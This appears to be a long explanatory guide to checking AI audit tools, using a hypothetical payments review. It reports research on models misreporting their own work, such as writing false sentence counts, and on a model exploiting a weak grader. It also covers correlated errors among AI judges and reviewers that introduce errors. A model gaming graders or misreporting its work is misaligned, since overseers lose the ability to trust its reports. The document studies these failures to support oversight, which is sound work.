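In the payments review, the real cause of a finding might be a column in the supplier list. Suppose someone marked a printing firm "high risk" three years ago after a dispute that the company has since settled. The tool flags a £7,200 payment to the firm and gives the unusually round amount as the reason. An auditor who tests only that explanation won't find out whether the column affected the result. A better test is to run the tool ten times on a copy of the data with the column blanked out, then ten times with it restored. If the finding never appears without the column and always appears with it, the column matters, even though the tool's explanation doesn't mention it.

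It is reasonable to read the explanation anyway. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argued that a chain of thought can be very informative even if it isn't a perfect record of the computation. If the working includes "no credit notes in the files, so assume there was no refund", the auditor has quickly found a weakness. The absence of such a sentence proves little, because the tool may have made the same assumption without writing it down.

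For some tasks, the tool can avoid the problem by writing a program that ordinary software runs. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into code and the code produces the answer. If the tool finds duplicates with a database query, the query is a faithful account of how it selected them, and the auditor can read it and run it again. This doesn't work for questions that nobody can reduce to code, such as whether a contract's terms are unusually generous.

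### Training models to report their own faults

Developers have also tried to make models better at answering questions about their own work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a second output, called a *confession*. The confession listed the instructions that the answer should have followed, assessed whether the answer had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate model rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowered the reward for the main answer.

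In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even though the counts were wrong. The confession then reported that the letter didn't meet the requirement. An audit tool could similarly mark a payment "agreed to invoice" without having opened the invoice. A confession that revealed this would be very useful.

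Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases on average. The share of its faults that it failed to report depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it did so in half the cases, it failed to report about one fault in eleven, but if it did so in only a tenth of them, it failed to report nearly half.

OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The main answers increasingly exploited the grader's weaknesses, but the confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. This suggests that a model can stay honest about its faults even when the incentives for its main answers are bad, though the evidence comes from the developer's own small-scale proof of concept.

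The remaining failures matter more for auditing. Almost all occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its own mistake. A confession can reveal a shortcut the model took, but not an error it never detected. The haulage finding was such an error. The tool had followed its instructions, so an honest confession would have reported full compliance. Listing the lack of receipts in the files as an uncertainty might have helped, but the tool would have had to identify receipts as relevant.

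### What theory adds

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in the abstract, in which a client pays a company to analyse data but doesn't trust the company and lacks the resources to repeat the work. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) calls the company the *prover* and the client the *verifier*. In the simplest version, both can draw random examples from the same population. The prover proposes a rule for classifying the examples, the two exchange messages, and the verifier either accepts a rule or rejects the exchange.

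In a valid protocol, a verifier working with an honest prover must very probably end up with a rule whose error rate is within a chosen margin, ε, of the lowest in a given family of rules. If the prover is dishonest, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier must very probably either reject or still end up with a rule that good. This protection applies whether the prover is lying, confused or eager to please.

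Measuring how often a proposed rule is wrong is fairly easy. Estimating this to within ε takes a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/ε², however complicated the rule is. Showing that the rule is close to the best available is harder. A rule that is wrong 15% of the time could be excellent or very poor, depending on how well the alternatives do. Similarly, an auditor can check the payments that a tool flagged much more easily than they can show that a better search wouldn't have found many more.

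Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with a prover's help, verification can take much less data than learning. For one family of rules, the verifier needs roughly the square root of the amount of data needed to learn a good rule. Ignoring constants, 100 examples could be enough to verify a result that took 10,000 to find. But the researchers also constructed a family for which verification takes about as much data as learning.

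In one of their protocols, the verifier asks the prover to look up many values, and designs the questions so that its own random examples reveal the right answers to a random subset. A prover that gives false answers risks giving one to a question whose answer the verifier already knows.

The verifier always needs some data of its own. In the lecture slides *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026), one of the paper's authors, gives a minimum for every family of rules. The number of examples must be at least proportional to √d/ε², where d measures the family's complexity.

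The number can't be zero. Suppose the auditor knows nothing about the payments except what the tool reports. A tool that has misread them could give exactly the answers that an accurate tool would give about another company, whose payments really were like that. The auditor couldn't find out which case was real by asking the tool questions, but might by looking at a single bank statement. In practice, a tool that is wrong will often contradict itself, and persistent questioning can expose this, but consistent answers may still be wrong.

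Goldwasser and colleagues also distinguish between running a computation correctly and getting a good result. Cryptographic methods can prove that a company ran the program it promised to run, but they can't detect that the company used skewed or poor data. A software supplier might prove that its tool processed the payments file exactly as designed, but the proof wouldn't show that the receipts ledger was missing.

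These theorems are about rules learned from random examples, so they don't give the number of payments an auditor should check. The method is easier to apply to an audit. The tool does most of the analysis and gives a fixed answer in a testable form, and the auditor tests a small part of that answer against separate records.

### Checking an itemised list

Suppose a manager asks how much the company paid in fuel surcharges last year, and the tool gives a figure of £312,000. That figure is hard to check because the surcharges could be anywhere in 120,000 payments. The auditor asks for an itemised list with the payment number, invoice number and amount of every surcharge, which comes to 2,400 lines. The auditor saves a copy before choosing which lines to check, so that nobody can correct those lines first.

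The auditor then adds up the amounts in a spreadsheet. If they come to £297,000, the tool's answer doesn't match its own list. If they come to £312,000, the auditor uses a random number generator to choose 30 lines and vouches each one to the haulier's invoice. At five minutes a line, this takes two and a half hours, while checking the whole list would take 200.

If 10% of the lines are wrong, the chance that all 30 chosen lines are right is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the auditor has about a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong line. That chance is much lower when errors are rarer.

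| Share of lines that are wrong | Chance that 30 random lines include a wrong one | Lines to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

The theoretical literature uses the same combination of recalculation and testing. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026), the verifier repeats the prover's calculation with the prover's values and checks those values against its own data. Both steps are needed because a correct total of invented amounts is still wrong. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025), which is about measuring how training data affect a model, the prover does most of the calculations and the verifier repeats a small random subset. The protocol includes a proof that a limited number of undetected errors won't spoil the final estimate.

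An auditor needs something like that proof too, because 30 correct lines can't rule out errors in several per cent of the list. That uncertainty may be acceptable for next year's fuel budget, but if the organisation is demanding money back from a particular haulier, the auditor should check every line in the claim. Errors may also be concentrated in a few large amounts. If one of the 2,400 lines is an invented surcharge of £60,000, a random sample of 30 has only a 1.25% chance of including it, so it makes sense to check the largest lines as well.

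None of this tests what the tool left off the list, such as surcharges on scanned invoices that it couldn't read. To find these omissions, the auditor has to start from other records, as with payments missing from the ledger file. For debts missing from a company's accounts, the FRC's standard suggests sources such as unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements.

For the surcharges, the auditor could ask the hauliers for copies of their invoices, choose 30 surcharges at random from those, and look for each one on the tool's list. If the list omits 10% of all surcharges, there is again about a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 is missing. The auditor shouldn't tell the tool which surcharges are in the sample, for the same reason that the verifier in the theory doesn't reveal which answers it knows. Randomly sampling unflagged payments is a similar check for omissions from the tool's list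 of findings.

### Questions to ask, and the records that test the answers

The wording of a question can change the tool's answer, so "What was this payment for?" is better than "Wasn't this a second delivery?" The auditor should save the first reply before objecting to anything. Important questions are worth asking again in a new session, where the tool can't see the earlier discussion.

The table gives some useful questions for the payments review. Each has a record that could show the answer to be wrong.

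| Question for the tool | Record that tests the answer |
|---|---|
| Which files did the search cover, and how many records did it read from each? | The tool's processing log, compared with counts and totals from the accounting system |
| Which records would prove this finding wrong? | Those records themselves, such as the receipts ledger, credit notes and delivery notes |
| Which rule or contract term does this payment break? | The signed contract or purchasing policy in force on the payment date |
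| How does the amount break down, line by line? | The original invoices, with the total recalculated in a spreadsheet |
| How did the search decide that two suppliers were the same? | Registration numbers and bank details in the supplier records |
| Which other payments fit the same pattern? | A database query on the payment ledger that the auditor runs |
| Which steps were incomplete, and which files were unreadable? | The log of files opened and errors reported, and a sample of the original scans |

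The tool's answer to "How confident are you?" is harder to test, because no single record can show that a stated confidence of 90% was wrong. But the auditor can test it using the random 100 findings that someone has already checked. Suppose the tool stated at least 90% confidence in 40 of them. If 37 of the 40 were real problems, its confidence is a useful guide to which findings to check first. If only 28 were real, that is 70%, the same rate as for the whole batch, and the auditor should ignore the stated confidence.

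## Whether explanations help people catch errors

A reviewer who reads a finding and the tool's reasons for it can accept it, reject it or open the records. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, summarises research on the mistakes people make with automated advice. They make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss problems the software did not flag. In the invented payments review, demanding £48,200 from the haulage firm would be an error of commission. Assuming the 119,400 unflagged payments are all in order would lead to errors of omission. A tool's explanations can mainly help with errors of commission, because the tool gives reasons only for the payments it flags.

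### Feature scores, written rationales and citations

A *feature score* measures how much one field, such as the amount or the date, contributed to a model's output. SHAP, a common method, calculates these scores using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, with the fields as the players.

Suppose a model scores how unusual payments are from 0 to 100, using only the amount and whether the supplier recently changed its bank account. The average score is 10, but a £14,750 payment to a cleaning contractor scores 90. The expected score is 20 if only the amount is known and 40 if only the change of account is known. If the amount comes first, it adds 10 points and the change of account then adds 70. In the other order, the change of account adds 30 and the amount adds 50. SHAP averages each field's contribution across the two orders, which gives the amount 30 points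 and the change of account 50. These add up to the 80-point gap between this payment's score and the average.

The auditor now knows that the change of account had the most influence on the model's result. But the scores would be the same whether the contractor had really switched banks or a thief had sent a forged letter. To find out which, the auditor has to ring the contractor on a number from an older record. With dozens of fields, software usually can't work through every ordering of them, and *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes methods such as SHAP as approximations of a model's true reasoning.

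A *written rationale* gives reasons in prose, for example that a payment is suspicious because the account changed four days earlier. A model's step-by-step working is a long rationale. A *citation* points to a record, such as the letter asking for the change. Many findings combine all of these, but only the citation gives the reviewer a record to open.

### More agreement, whether the advice is right or wrong

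Researchers had hoped that explanations would show people when to distrust advice, because bad advice would come with bad reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people. Some judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the answer.

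On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level were right 89% of the time, or 88% when the main type of explanation was added. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, that explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

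The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. An auditor may not get the same chance to learn, because a false alarm about a contract can look like a real breach.

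That experiment predates modern chatbots, but a later one with language models found much the same. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources. Without links, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. (Agreement with wrong answers was high from the start because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

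A few of the explanations contradicted themselves. One answer stated that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas lay eggs too. People accepted wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it wasn't. Contradictions therefore helped people catch errors, but they still missed most of them. This result comes from only three questions.

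### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People may accept bad advice because checking it takes too much effort, rather than because they trust it blindly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which exit a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

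The highlighted path reduced *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, on the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), but not measurably on small and medium ones. Solving a large maze by eye is slow, but following a highlighted line and watching for walls is fairly quick. When a medium maze came with written directions instead ("left, up, right" and so on), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests that how carefully people check is partly a choice.

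Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, most of which used feature scores. In those three, the pair also did better than either alone when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is strong, but five cases are not many, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

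The argument fits auditing well. Finding one duplicate among 120,000 payments is hard, like solving a huge maze, but checking it is as easy as following the highlighted path, because the auditor only has to compare two cited ledger lines with a bank statement. A finding that a contract's terms are "unusually generous" is harder to check. However long the tool's rationale is, the auditor has to read the contract and compare it with others to judge the reasons, which is most of the work of reaching a view without the tool.

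Checking an explanation can also sometimes confirm an answer but not refute it. Fok and Weld point out that an illegal path through a maze doesn't prove that no legal path exists. Likewise, a wrong citation for a flagged payment doesn't prove that the payment is in order.

Mazes also differ from company records in that a maze shows everything needed to check a route through it. In the haulage case, the tool never received the ledger that recorded the refund, so a quick check of the cited lines would only have made the false finding look more convincing.

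The links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues are closer to an audit tool's citations. When answers had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and cut agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Explanations, unlike links, did not improve both figures. But when answers had both links and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was 77%, almost the same as the 78% with neither.

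Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so part of that gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to do so. Even those who clicked were usually wrong in those cases, which suggests that people can open a source without testing the claim against it.

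### Auditors who give a machine too little weight

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public with little at stake. Auditors have training, legal duties and a habit of asking for evidence, and some research finds that they tend instead to discount evidence from AI. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) studied auditors whose own firm's evidence contradicted a client's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections to the estimate when that evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

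An earlier version of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 170 audit seniors took part. They reviewed a bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. Their audit firm's evidence suggested that the allowance was too low, which would overstate profits. Half the auditors read that the evidence came from the firm's valuation group, and half that it came from its AI system. Both groups saw the same evidence and the same description of its accuracy.

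The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property securing its loans. In one version, loan officers and analysts used their own judgement and various methods. In the other, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly. The auditors discounted the AI's evidence only in the second version, where the bank's process looked more objective. But the bank had chosen the market data itself, so a uniform process could still have produced a biased figure.

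The experiment shows that a label changed the auditors' conclusion when the evidence was the same. It can't show that they should have trusted the AI more, since they might have trusted the human specialists too much. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, suggest that auditors probably use "human or machine" as a shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking hard about the evidence.

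A good track record may not fully solve this. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found that a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased people's reliance on human advisers more than on algorithms. The difference was larger for decisions about financial reporting than for those about running the business. This matters for the payments review because a tool with 70% precision will make many visible mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using automated aids.

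How a firm describes its software can also affect how much reviewers rely on it. Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, found that auditors were more willing to rely on algorithms that learn. The Gies College of Business (2025), where Ulla teaches, advises firms to be open about how adaptable their systems are, how uncertain the results are and who oversees them. Reviewers may trust a tool more if they read in the training slides that "it learns from your data", although the phrase is no evidence that the tool's findings are correct.

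### Professionals who give a machine too much weight

People who audit for a living or work with similar tools sometimes rely too much on AI. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied 71 people testing generative AI systems for harmful behaviour. Each worked both with and without AI agents. The agents helped them find more ways to make the systems misbehave, but the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. The drafts may have been good, but a reviewer who barely edits a report adds little protection if it is wrong.

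In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent could override a fraud-detection model's classification and write a justification. The paper concludes that a coherent justification created misplaced confidence and was not evidence of better judgement. It recommends that researchers measure reliance on a system's output separately from reliance on its explanation, because one can be much more reliable than the other. An audit team could do the same by recording whether a reviewer accepted a finding after opening a record or after reading only the explanation.

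These results are consistent with each other if reviewers' responses to a tool's output depend on what alternative they have. Commerford and colleagues gave auditors a client's rival figure, backed by a respectable method, and the auditors moved towards it. The people who accepted drafts with few changes had a finished text and would have had to do more work to produce an alternative.

An auditor could make both mistakes on the same afternoon in the payments review. A purchasing manager answers one finding with a neat spreadsheet of agreed prices, and the auditor drops the finding even though the manager prepared the spreadsheet. The auditor then accepts the next finding because it comes with a fluent paragraph and nobody disputes it. Telling staff to trust the tool less would encourage the first mistake, and telling them to trust it more would encourage the second. It would be better to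 require the same evidence for dismissing a finding as for accepting one.

### Does showing the model's working help?

The FRC suggests building tools that give an explanation with each output, so that auditors don't misinterpret its meaning, scope, limitations or certainty. The explanation may include the tool's chain of thought and references to the information considered. *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI?*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, predicts that misinterpretation and misuse will take audit firms more work to address than the other risks in the guidance.

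Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran one of the closest tests of this idea in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed very hard science and maths problems, each with an AI's answer, to people who had finished high school. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

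| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full working accepted many more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The working did no visible harm, but it didn't help people catch errors either. The researchers' conclusion, that showing the working makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, is stronger than these figures support.

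The two-sided explanation was the only one that clearly improved both figures, which is why Palod and colleagues favour it. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-percentage-point gap could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly 730 wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size.

The best format also depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose reviewers in the payments review behaved like these participants and never opened a record. With the full working, they would accept about 315 of the 420 real problems and 97 of the 180 false alarms. With arguments for and against, they would accept about 284 real problems and 84 false alarms, which is 13 fewer false alarms but also 31 fewer real problems. Reviewers would make so many errors with either format that reading the explanation would be a poor substitute for checking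 the records.

The format of an explanation can affect how well people find errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, and planted one error in some of it. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into smaller questions, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step working. With the formats they preferred, they also more often reported errors in sound reasoning, and they had high trust and little willingness to check. Similarly, participants in the study by Palod and colleagues rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other format, and it was also the format with which they most often accepted wrong answers. An organisation that chooses a tool by asking staff which explanations they like could therefore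 choose one whose errors they are less likely to catch.

Missing steps in an AI's reasoning are especially hard to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues gave 800 people one piece of AI reasoning each, some of it altered, about whether the behaviour in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. People flagged an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but only 39% with a missing step. They also flagged an error in about 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound, so some of that 39% was probably guesswork. Judging moral reasoning is very different from checking ledgers, but the result matches the problem with the haulage finding, where nothing on the page looked wrong.

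Adding confident phrases such as "without doubt" also cut readers' odds of flagging an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, though readers didn't report trusting the model more. A firm can easily remove this effect by instructing the tool to leave such phrases out.

None of these experiments tests the FRC's concern that someone will misread a correct output. In the FRC's example of a tool that checks contracts for leases, a chain of thought might help by showing that the tool looked for nothing else. But a one-line statement of scope would do this with much less reading, and it wouldn't depend on whether the model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its output. There is better evidence for the references the FRC suggests than for the reasoning, because the links tested by Kim and colleagues made people agree with wrong answers less often.

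### Form a view first

A reviewer can decide what the records show before seeing the tool's conclusion. For a possible duplicate payment, the reviewer would get the two payment records, the invoices and the bank statements, write down "duplicate", "not a duplicate" or "can't tell", and only then read the tool's explanation.

Researchers have tested this kind of measure, which they call a *cognitive forcing function*, outside auditing. It makes people think before they can rely on the AI, for example by delaying its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which these steps made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. People performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

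Rejecting correct advice from the tool matters less if the disagreement leads to a check. When the auditor's first view differs from the tool's finding, someone should look for another record rather than automatically accept either. This method takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to use it for large payments, accusations against a person and a random sample of everything else. The sample will also show how often reviewers who see the tool's reason first reach a different answer from those who don't.

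### Put the record beside the claim

The tool should display the cited record next to the sentence that relies on it, with the relevant line highlighted. Kim and colleagues tested a weaker version of this, links that people had to click, and most people never clicked. They suggest placing sources above explanations but didn't test that. The maze experiments provide indirect support, because a path drawn on the maze was more useful than the same path written beside it.

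For the haulage finding, the screen might show the two ledger lines, with the invoice number marked in each and the written reason underneath. The image has to come from the accounting system, not from text that the language model has retyped.

### State what the tool did not search

Each finding should list the records the tool searched and the relevant ones it didn't. For the haulage firm, this would read "Searched: payment ledger, invoices, purchase orders, contracts. Not searched: receipts ledger, credit notes." A reviewer would then know where to look for a refund. Such a list is needed because most people in the experiment by Park and colleagues didn't notice a missing step, but the experiment didn't test whether a list like this solves the problem.

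Ordinary software can list the relevant records the AI tool didn't open by comparing the log of opened files with the auditor's own list of records that could overturn each type of finding. The language model shouldn't write this list from memory. A warning should appear only where a missing record could change the answer, because reviewers will probably stop reading the warnings if all 600 findings carry the same long paragraph about limitations.

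An organisation can test any of these layouts on its own staff. Suppose auditors have already checked 100 findings and know that 30 are false alarms. Ten reviewers who are new to the findings each judge all 100, five with the old layout and five with the new one. That gives 150 judgements of false alarms per layout, which gives a good chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points. The organisation should also count the real problems that each group rejects, because reviewers who reject everything would catch every false alarm.

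## Using a second AI or a fixed calculation as the check

Checking all 600 findings in the hypothetical payments review by hand would take about 300 hours, so an organisation may want to automate the checking. It could ask the same model to review its findings under new instructions, pass them to a different model, or run ordinary code that recomputes totals, matches invoice numbers and tests rules. Each check is less useful the more often it gets the same items wrong as the audit tool.

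Suppose a ledger contains 1,000 real problems, and the tool and a second reviewer each miss 200 of them. If they miss problems independently, the reviewer misses 20% of the 200 that the tool missed, so both miss 40 problems, or 4% of the total. If the reviewer instead misses 60% of those 200, both miss 120, or 12%. Testing the reviewer's accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the difference, because it misses 200 of the 1,000 problems in either case.

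An auditor can use planted errors to measure how often both reviewers miss the same ones. In the earlier invented test, the tool flagged 40 of 50 planted errors. If a second model is given the ten that the tool missed and finds four, it has missed 60% of them. Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% interval is about 31% to 83%), but even this small test could show that the two don't fail independently. Statisticians express the overlap as a correlation between errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both reviewers always fail together. In the 12% example it is 0.5.

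### The same model, asked again

A language model may correct a mistake in someone else's text but not the same mistake in its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors into either a user's message or the model's own output. Across 14 open models, the success rate for correcting these errors was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. A model may therefore be more likely to correct an error in its own finding if the user pastes the finding into a new session as if someone else had written it.

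The benefit may be small for mistakes that models make on their own. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as if they were a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. These errors may come from gaps in a model's knowledge, whereas a model usually has the knowledge to fix a simple planted error. The 14 models tested are also old and had no special training in reasoning.

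In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 finds errors in its own work when it reviews that work in a new session. The model had written code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. It found 27.1% of the errors on average in a new session, compared with 28.3% in a single review in the original session and 22.7% when it reviewed the work a second time in that session. The new session therefore had no clear advantage over a single review in the original session. Song had first reported such an advantage, but withdrew the claim because it depended on one of three runs and the records of another run were unreliable.

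Asking an AI the same question many times adds little information. If the errors in *n* answers have an average correlation of *r*, the answers carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a typical correlation of about 0.9 when a small model repeatedly estimated the same quantity. At that correlation, 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

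In the payments review, the same model might still catch a misquoted amount or a conclusion that goes beyond the cited records. But it would not find a record that is missing from the files, such as the haulage firm's refund, however many new sessions were run.

### A different model

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

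Shared errors also affect how models mark each other's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

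Two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are independent. If each is right on 90% of findings, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Goel and colleagues build on a measure that counts only agreement above this level. If the two models agreed on 94% of findings, they would be 12 percentage points above it, out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.67.

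Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither, a task similar to checking a citation. Together, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the study counted the majority view of 100 people as right and the sample included many items on which people disagreed.

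Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors can overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so the three provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding eight other models, five of them much weaker, raised that equivalent to 3.8 but lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. A weak model is therefore a poor reviewer even if it makes different mistakes.

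When AI tools disagree, it is better to open the records than to take a vote. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

A different model can still find problems that the original missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested GPT-5.4 on the same 150 planted errors as Claude. In one run, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, while two reviews by Claude found 64. GPT-5.4 did worse on the errors that Claude had missed, missing 69% of them compared with 57% of all the errors.

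That gain may have come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The result also came from one of the most favourable pairings, and none of the material was accounting records. The experiment supports using a strong second model to look for more problems, but not assuming the data is sound when that model finds none.

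### When a second model spoils sound work

An AI reviewer can introduce errors as well as remove them. In *SIRIS* (2026), models decided whether a research recommendation still held despite errors in the simulation behind it, then reviewed their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a net gain of only two. Huang and colleagues found that some audit workpapers scored lower after an AI review.

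Some false corrections come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In the experiment with GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, Song attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms to such gaps, and 136 of those were claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist. An AI audit reviewer could similarly replace a current tax rate with an outdated one if the rate changed after the model was trained.

Suppose a second model reviews the 600 flagged payments and rejects half of the 180 false alarms but also 10% of the 420 real problems. If the software deletes everything the model rejects, precision rises from 70% to 81%, but 42 real problems are lost and recall falls from 64% to 57%. If a person checks the 132 rejected findings instead, the work takes about 66 hours and the 42 real problems stay in the report. The second model should therefore have permission only to add comments to a saved copy of the findings.

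It also seems sensible to ask for errors and repairs separately. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) cites research in which models misjudged correct code more often when prompts demanded explanations and fixes. In the paper's own tests, earlier audit and repair work in the conversation cut false alarms by up to 11.5 percentage points, but the checker got no better at telling sound work from faulty. A fall in false alarms may therefore only mean that the checker is flagging less work overall.

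### What ordinary code can check

A short program can check in seconds whether the ledger lines cited in each of the 600 findings exist, whether the supplier, date and amount match, and whether the total is correct. It will reject an invented payment number even if the explanation sounds plausible.

Code can also be wrong, and it repeats the same mistake every time it runs. A program that finds duplicate payments by looking for identical invoice numbers will miss any invoice that a clerk entered once as "INV-731" and once as "731". If the model that produced the finding also writes the program, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Someone should read the code and test it on a set of payments whose duplicates are already known before relying on it.

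### How AUDITFLOW combines agents and fixed checks

In *AUDITFLOW*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses code for the calculations and language models to decide what to investigate. It checks figures in company reports filed in XBRL, a format that gives each number a machine-readable label, period and unit. If a company reports total assets of 100 but current and non-current assets of 60 and 45, the system should report a violation and give 105 as the expected value.

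The system works in five steps:

1. Ordinary software builds two linked maps, one of the accounting rules and one of the figures in the filing.
2. Two agents investigate the figure. One starts from the rules and the other from the filing. They choose what to look up, while fixed tools retrieve the figures and do the arithmetic.
3. Before an agent may finish, it must run three checks: whether the figure has a permitted sign, whether its components add up to it, and whether breakdowns, for example by business segment, match the total. The agent that starts from the filing must also look up the figure's history. If an agent tries to stop early, the software refuses and lists the missing checks.
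4. If the agents disagree about the verdict or the broken rules, a third agent sends them back to investigate, up to three times.
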